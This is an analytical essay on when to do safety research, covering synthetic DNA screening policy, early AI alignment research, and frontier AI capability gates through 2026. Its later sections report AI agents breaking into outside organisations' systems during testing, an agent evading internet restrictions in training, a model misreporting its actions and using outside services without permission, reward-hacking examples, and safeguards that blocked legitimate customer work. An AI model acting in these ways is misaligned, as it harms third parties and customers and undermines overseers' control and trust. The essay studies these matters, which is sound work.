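One drawback of warning early is that nobody can withdraw a published idea, and a project that is very expensive in 2024 may be much cheaper by 2040. The years gained therefore help only if people use them to put controls in place. Esvelt thought the effort had succeeded so far, since most people now seemed to agree that nobody should make mirror life. That agreement is valuable, but it is weaker than a law and depends on everyone with the necessary skills continuing to accept it.

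### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one control that applies to many biological dangers. Researchers can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of known germs and toxins, and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it.

The danger became public in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them said that they meant it as a warning, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Demonstrating a danger in this way persuades people, but it reveals more than an argument does.

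Some companies had already started to protect themselves by screening DNA orders. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first, and it helped test screening software after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2004 George Church, who later co-wrote the gene-drive paper and signed the mirror-life warning, proposed that every supplier screen every order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA. He had taken scientific advice to make it as harmless as possible, so he exposed the gap in the checks at little risk.

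That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on precautions. They wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened, and they worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

In 2009, gene synthesis companies argued about the cost of screening orders. A group of German firms wanted human experts to examine the closest match for each order. Two large manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a continually updated list of dangerous sequences, which would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the main voluntary standard for screening.

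Screening began while the industry was small, so companies could build it into their normal procedures. Making it compulsory took much longer. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended common standards and a rule that federal grant money could buy DNA only from suppliers that followed them. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, the first of its kind from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It did not tie screening to federal research money until April 2024, more than 17 years after the board's advice.

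In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 rules. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening tools that a government institute has tested. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

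The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that sells only to them can still skip screening and save the expense. The head of one supplier complains in Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that firms which refuse to screen may win business from those that do. This is the bad equilibrium that Tegmark described, and the careful companies have asked the government to end it. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined DNA manufacturers and Nobel laureates in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

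Makers of electrical goods had a commercial reason to pay for safety testing, because customers preferred products with a UL safety label. Buyers of synthetic DNA gain nothing from the seller's checks on orders, which protect other people. They are therefore unlikely to pay extra for the checks, and the industry probably needs a law requiring them.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and H.R. 10197 followed in the House in August. Neither had become law by mid-November. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt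 the proposal in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled because of a dispute over other kinds of genetic modification.

An American law would also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies would have to comply or give up a large market. They also warn that lists of known dangers may soon be out of date, because AI tools can help people design sequences that resemble nothing on the lists. Regulators will have to keep paying for research on screening after they make screening compulsory.

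Even the results of safety research need careful handling. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Publishing each supplier's test results would put pressure on careless suppliers, but it would also show attackers which ones to order from.

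## AI safety research before capable systems existed

The biologists who warned about mirror life had no mirror bacterium to study, but they knew how ordinary bacteria live and how immune systems recognise them. People who worried about human-level AI in the 2000s had less knowledge to work from, because nobody knew what kind of program it would be. Over the next two decades, some of them worked on a mathematical theory of ideal machines, and others experimented on programs that played video games. Many AI researchers thought it was too early for either kind of research.

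The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published Grace's studies of Szilárd and Asilomar, began in 2000 with the goal of bringing about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community of people interested in the risks of AI, and made theoretical research its main focus in 2013.

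### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, a Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and it might then become crowded and polluted, but he argued that nobody could do anything productive about that yet. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to join one.

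Ng had technical reasons for his view. Translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, which nobody had. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he also wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", when the real problem was that AI would displace workers.

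Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars makes waiting look safe because overpopulation builds up slowly, so settlers would have years to build more housing. AI developers can safely wait only if they also get a long warning and can then finish the research quickly. They can't finish it quickly if it requires many steps that must be done in order, as Ord described. But Ng could be wrong about how far off advanced AI is and still be right that people in 2015 would choose the wrong problems to work on.

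### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico a few weeks before Ng's interview. The institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 8,000 people eventually did. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, a leading AI company, and George Church, the geneticist who had co-written the gene-drive paper. They did not have to agree on when human-level AI would arrive, and they did not ask anyone to stop building AI systems.

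On 15 January Elon Musk promised $10 million for grants to carry out the letter's proposals, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Early research was therefore being funded by a donor outside the competition, which Tegmark's argument about the bad equilibrium suggests is necessary.

In a longer document that accompanied the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) answered the objection that human-level AI was too unlikely to worry about. They wrote that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, given how badly experts have predicted such things. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Szilárd thought of the chain reaction. They also argued that a modest investment in research could make sense even if the chance was low, just as people insure their homes although most homes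 never burn down.

The insurance comparison is a good reply to someone who says the danger is improbable, but it does not answer Ng's claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. Research helps only if somebody studied the right problem, while an insurer pays whenever the house burns. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Full cover is worth about $300 on average, but if the insurer had only a one in ten chance of paying after a fire, the policy would be worth about $30. Szilárd is an awkward example because he was right about the danger but spent five years on the wrong mechanism.

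Russell and his co-authors had a better answer to Ng, a list of research topics. It began with short-term research, and the first topic was which jobs AI would automate and when, the problem Ng cared about most. They also listed autonomous weapons, privacy, and legal liability for self-driving cars. For computer scientists, they proposed work on how to prove that a system meets its specification, check that the specification describes what people want, keep intruders out, and regain control of a system that goes wrong.

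"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) illustrates a bad specification with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designer tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have specified a clean floor. This kind of fault can occur in a machine that isn't very intelligent, so researchers could already study it in 2015 and hope that the results would also apply to later systems.

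The 2015 list of research priorities seems to have been broad enough to last. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, presents many of its proposals as possible approaches to those priorities. But this is weak evidence of foresight, because a list that covers law, economics, security and control will include something relevant to almost any kind of AI.

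### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord had argued in 2014 that most direct research on a distant risk should wait. Owen Cotton-Barratt, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that nobody knew how distant AI was. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he compared a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with one in which it arrived in 20 to 70 years. Most people thought the later scenario was much more likely, but he asked whether an extra hour of safety research should nevertheless go towards the earlier one.

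His answer depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Then 100 researcher-years give a 25 per cent chance of success, 1,000 give 50 per cent, and 10,000 give 75 per cent. The chance grows with the logarithm of the total effort, x:

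chance of success = a + c × ln(x)

Here a and c are constants. One more unit of work raises the chance by about c/x, so its value is proportional to 1/x. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about a tenth of a percentage point if the total is 100 researcher-years, and a hundredth of a point if the total is 1,000.

People will have less time to work on the problem if AI arrives soon, so x will be smaller and each hour will count for more. Writing S for the scenario in which AI arrives soon and L for the one in which it arrives later, Cotton-Barratt compared the value v of an extra unit of work on each:

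v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In this formula, p is the probability that people will face the scenario, and n is how relevant a unit of today's work will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. The total relevant work that people will do before they need the answer is r. It takes the place of x, so the ratio is the other way up. The constant c drops out if the two problems are about equally uncertain. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at his institute:

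| Ratio | What it compares | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI arriving soon and later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each scenario | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work on the later and the early scenario | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done on the later and the early scenario | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians of the first three ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An hour spent preparing for early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as an hour spent preparing for later AI, even though early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely. The researchers expected ten times as much work on the later scenario, so each extra hour on it would matter about a tenth as much.

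This calculation assumes that working now has no effect on how much other people do afterwards. Cotton-Barratt made a second model with the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If somebody increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1 per cent today, the total will still be 1 per cent higher whenever AI arrives. The logarithm of the total rises by the same amount on any date, so it no longer matters how much time is left. What matters is how many hours it takes to add 1 per cent, and that depends on h, the work people have already done:

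v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

In this model, an hour spent on the later scenario is worth about 50% more than an hour spent on the early one. Cotton-Barratt deliberately built the two models to err in opposite directions, and he thought the truth lay between them.

The individual estimates varied much more than the two models did. In the first model, the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes work on the later scenario about eight times as valuable as work on the early one. The highest estimates give 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153, in favour of the early scenario. Probably no single researcher held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, so this range overstates their disagreement. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The estimates varied too much for a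 funder to use them to divide a budget, but they do show that the low probability of early AI was not a sufficient reason to ignore it.

The answer also depends on the logarithmic assumption, which Cotton-Barratt warned strongly affected the result. If each hour were equally valuable regardless of the total hours worked, the r ratio would disappear, leaving 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, and work on the later scenario would be three times as valuable.

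He also suspected that fear of looking silly kept people away from the early scenario even when it deserved their attention. If the chance of early AI is 1 per cent, it will almost certainly not come early, and people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste.

"Soon" meant by 2035. In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, was 2040. In July 2026 it was October 2032. Anyone who accepts that date should put p(S)/p(L) above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1 and the other medians are unchanged, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour the early scenario.

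Not everyone accepts it. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert chose 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The survey's definition of AGI was demanding: AI must outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The other ratios have also changed, since many more people work on the early scenario now than in 2015.

### How fast to spend the money

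Donors who wanted to reduce the risk also had to decide how much to spend each year and how much to save. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) treat all the donors as a single funder with about $4 billion. Each year the funder can buy safety research or influence over AI developers, or leave the money invested. Research and influence together determine how well prepared people are when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest overall chance of success, given how likely AGI is to arrive in each year.

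Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that donors were then spending 3 per cent at most. These are their approximate averages for 2022 to 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
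| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6% |

The earlier AGI is likely to arrive, the more a donor should spend now. A harder safety problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but a reason to save if it is decades away. In that case a small effort now would achieve little, while a larger fund might later reach the level where additional spending makes much more difference.

The exact percentages do not deserve much confidence. The model has about 40 inputs that a user can change, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each of his own for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Following the best plan instead of spending a steady 4 per cent a year improved the result by about 39 per cent in the medium case with AGI expected in 2030, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with AGI expected in 2050.

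Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of the donors' money partly on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which they put at $17 billion, more than half of the wealth they counted. They published on 24 October 2022, and the estimate was out of date by 11 November, when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy. At the end of November, Cook added a simulation that varied most of the inputs at random and allowed the capital to shrink. In that simulation, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, lower than most of the earlier figures but still higher than donors' actual rate had been.

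Cook and Corlouer also had to guess how quickly research goes out of date. They thought that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1 and 30 per cent of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. Ord had suggested that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research, which falls within that range.

### MIRI's theory of ideal agents

Models like these can show how valuable early research would be if it were relevant, but we have to look at what the researchers produced to judge whether it was.

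MIRI's theorists studied agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. AIXI, a well-known ideal agent, has unlimited computing power and considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could represent. A real machine is much smaller than the world around it, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world, and the true explanation may not be among those it considers. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoning in this situation.

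Other theorists worked on AI systems that rewrite themselves. A cautious system might try to prove that its new version is safe before switching to it. If both versions reason by the same rules, the old one has to show that those rules can be trusted. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent set of rules powerful enough to do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the obvious kind of proof is impossible. Russell and colleagues included the problem in their long-term priorities.

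In 2017 MIRI began a larger project and kept most of it unpublished. Its researchers wanted a new basis for building AI that did not depend on gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, a problem that was too hard, or a wrong theory. He and his colleagues had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and its largest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave $4.38 million.

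MIRI made research in advance of capable AI its main work in 2013, but in 2023 it shifted its focus to policy and public communication. Its leaders now thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They kept some research going, and one colleague argued publicly that research was still what MIRI did best.

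Other specialists have criticised the theoretical work. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024. Two thought MIRI had relied too much on idealised models such as AIXI. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive, so few outsiders could correct their mistakes. The interviewer could not find anyone from MIRI available to reply.

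Evan Hubinger, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended its theoretical approach in an interview. He said that when MIRI did most of this research, nobody had a highly capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so theory was the best available option. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 communications plan complained that in 20 years MIRI had made no major prediction that evidence had confirmed. Another replied that people can foresee where a technology will end up without knowing the route. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds could fly and concluded that people could too, although his designs looked nothing like an aeroplane. This reply is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings but not of its technical research. Engineers can't make aeroplanes safe without knowing roughly how they will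 work, and MIRI had based that research on a kind of AI that nobody went on to build.

### Concrete problems and human preferences

Another group of researchers started with the methods that AI developers were already using. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot that had learned by trial and error, and described five ways it might cause an accident:

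- It might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way across the room.
- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depended on seeing no mess.
- It might need to know which objects were rubbish when nobody had time to answer every question.
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- It might use habits from an office in a factory, where they were dangerous.

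None of these problems requires a machine as intelligent as a person, and researchers could reproduce all of them in small experiments. The robot that hides a mess has much the same fault as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. Amodei and his colleagues described the faults in the language of ordinary machine learning, so other researchers could work on them without first deciding whether superintelligence was near.

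A year later Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of the six, tested a possible remedy with Jan Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A programmer normally has to write a formula for the reward. That is easy for a game with a score but very hard for a good backflip, and a careless formula leads to the vacuum cleaner's mistake.

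Christiano and his colleagues let people judge the behaviour instead. A person watched two clips of the program in action, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. From many such choices, a second program learned to predict which behaviour people would prefer. It gave each clip a score, R, and assumed that

chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 50 per cent. If A scores one point more, it is about 73 per cent. The researchers adjusted the scores until these predictions matched people's choices as closely as possible, then used the scores as the reward for the first program.

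A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The method also worked on several video games. The researchers calculated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. They also found a weakness when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

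Researchers had tried the safety method on games and toy robots before a team that included Christiano and Amodei applied it to language models in 2020. These models learn to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. The team had a model summarise posts from the internet, and people preferred its summaries to ones that humans had written. OpenAI then used the method to train models to follow instructions. It trained ChatGPT in the same way and released it in November 2022, and the product gained millions of users.

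This success weakens Hubinger's defence of pure theory. Christiano and his colleagues had no general-purpose model in 2017 either, but their experiments on much weaker systems led to a method that worked on stronger ones. They used neural networks and gradient descent, which later developers kept, while MIRI was looking for an alternative. They also learned within days whether an idea had failed, whereas Soares could not tell after three years why his project had failed. Some of this was luck, because if AI had taken a different course after 2017, the preference experiments might now look as misdirected as the theory does.

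How well this case supports doing safety research before a technology arrives depends on which technology we mean. The preference experiments came years before capable general-purpose AI. But reinforcement learning already existed, and the researchers studied its faults while others were improving it, so their work accompanied that technology.

### Whether safety research sped up capability work

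Learning from human preferences also made AI more useful. When OpenAI used it in 2022 to train language models to follow instructions, the people comparing their answers preferred those of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Critics argue that the technique helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and that this success drew money and rivals into AI and left less time for safety research. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out this possibility because it treats safety research and capability work as independent.

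Christiano responded to this objection in 2023. He argued that developers could have made their models nearly as useful by other means, such as having them imitate good examples. He also argued that holding the technique back would have hidden for a while what the models could do, and that progress might then have come more suddenly. He is not a neutral judge, but the first part of his argument is plausible. A company that wants a helpful assistant has good reason to ask customers which answers they like, and somebody would probably have thought of training a model on the replies. The research may have brought ChatGPT forward by months or by a year or two, but nobody can measure the difference.

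Early concern about safety may have sped up AI by inspiring people to start companies, much as Szilárd's fear of a German bomb led him to urge the Americans to begin work on their own. Worry about the dangers of AI played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of the 17 specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that these companies existed. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect that something had gone wrong. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT let the public and politicians see what AI could do.

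The preference method's commercial value also helps explain why companies adopted it so quickly. AI companies paid people to compare answers because customers preferred the resulting models, just as electrical manufacturers paid for UL's safety tests because customers preferred goods with the label. A precaution that made a model safer but no more pleasant to use would not have had that commercial advantage.

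## Safety research alongside frontier AI development

Christiano and his colleagues developed their preference method on video games and simulated robots. By 2026, safety researchers could study frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Companies were running these models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and in several tests the agents broke into outside organisations' computers. Researchers could now observe dangerous behaviour instead of having to imagine it, but their experiments could also cause accidents.

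### Whether researchers need the most capable models

Dario Amodei, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, he called on AI companies to slow down and explained, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, he argued, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

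This argument has some merit. A model that cannot plan several steps ahead cannot conceal a plan, so nobody can use it to test a method for detecting concealed plans. But the comparison with bacteria understates the value of earlier research, such as the preference experiments that Amodei himself helped run on much weaker programs in 2017.

The main objection is that somebody has to build a more capable model before anyone can study it, and building it encourages competitors to catch up. Amodei accepts part of this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the leading company can make up for this by setting an example that others copy, which he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take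 much more interest in the practice.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company can lead by example from second place but thinks it works less well. Neither has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or improved their habits, so an outsider cannot tell which effect is larger.

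Amodei's argument gives researchers a reason to study the models they already have, but little reason to want the next one soon. If researchers can learn so much from today's models, they would benefit from more time to study them before much stronger ones arrive. Amodei now wants to give them that time by slowing progress without halting it.

### The evidence dilemma

Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) called the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. To prevent severe harm, developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence that a model could cause it, because that evidence may come only from the harm itself. But by starting early, they may spend years on a danger that never appears.

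The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review written by about 100 specialists and backed by some thirty governments, describes a dilemma for policymakers. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma. The main difference is speed, since petrol fumes took decades to become a visible problem, whereas a new AI model can replace the last one within months.

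Shah and colleagues responded by working first on dangers from abilities whose development they could foresee, leaving more speculative ones for later. They assumed that developers would keep training neural networks by gradient descent, so they avoided MIRI's mistake of preparing for a kind of AI that nobody built. Because they thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they preferred safeguards that engineers could quickly add to existing methods over theories that might offer stronger guarantees but not be ready in time.

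"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, presents a plan that depends on "approximate continuity". It assumes that general abilities will grow without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, so tests on one model give a fair idea of what the next will be able to do. If that assumption is wrong, a model could pass every test and its successor could still have a dangerous ability that nobody had prepared for. Even steady progress could leave little time to react. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last but a new one arrives every six weeks instead of every six months, researchers have about a quarter of the time to study each step.

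### How a capability gate works

AI companies have tried to deal with the evidence dilemma through capability gates, which are rules that require a developer to add safeguards, or stop, when a model reaches a stated level of some dangerous ability. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds such levels in most of them. An earlier version found that the policies also set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were not good enough.

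The procedure that Shah and colleagues describe for misuse has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers work out how somebody could use a model to cause severe harm, and what the model would have to be able to do.
2. They write tests of that ability and decide what score would count as dangerous.
3. They test the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is.
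4. If the score is too low to be dangerous, work continues. If it is high enough, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts who can use it, and protects it from theft.
5. A separate group, called a red team, tries to get past these safeguards. Its members may receive inside knowledge, to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might put in.
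6. The developer goes ahead if the safeguards hold, and strengthens them or stops if they don't.

Requiring safeguards at a capability threshold works only if the research on them is done before a model reaches it. A company that doesn't know how to monitor a model at that point will have to stop until the research is done, or be tempted to lower its standard. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting when a model will reach each threshold and preparing the safeguards by then.

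OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place while it develops the model, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

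### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it. According to Amodei, the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own security tests earlier in the year, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports.

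Safety requirements for release could not have prevented these accidents, because they happened while the companies were still testing. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and before August the company had rated its models no higher than High for hacking. So agents that OpenAI had rated below Critical, or had not yet rated, were able to attack another company.

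Amodei worried that a group of agents with the same faults and more ability could, in six to twelve months, take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast. But Wildavsky thought people should learn from small accidents that reveal a fault before it can do much harm, and both companies changed their practices after the incident.

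### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level, and its release shows how a capability gate works in practice.

On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, even though it had no proof that the model had reached the Critical level.

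More extensive pauses soon followed. In mid-August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the systems it trained them in. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI meanwhile went on testing Astra. The model got a perfect score on a set of problems about known security flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. The company therefore made a new set from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Security experts also had it examine a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in them. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

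OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for a release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made five attempts would succeed at least once about 36 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore added other programs to monitor for misuse and limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers.

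OpenAI based another test on the Hugging Face accident. It gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and placed decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the decoys instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

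OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Because of the gate, OpenAI delayed training, added monitoring and restricted access. But OpenAI had written the rule, designed the tests and judged the results, and it stood to gain from the release. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and licensed reactors. OpenAI had also already spent a great deal on Astra by the time it had to decide, as happens with a finished reactor.

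### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work again within three weeks of releasing Astra. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in response. In a 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it wrote about resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

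On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the pause. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on the reasons. The new model was less honest than the first Astra about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. A company's new model can therefore be less safe than its predecessor, even if the predecessor did well in the same kind of test.

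OpenAI showed by cancelling the release that it was prepared to withhold a finished model, which is often hard for companies with a lot of money at stake. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, described this as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The company hoped to train later models from the same base, so it had not lost all its work. A model that customers loved but safety researchers considered dangerous would be a harder test of its willingness to cancel a release.

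### Anthropic's pledge to pause

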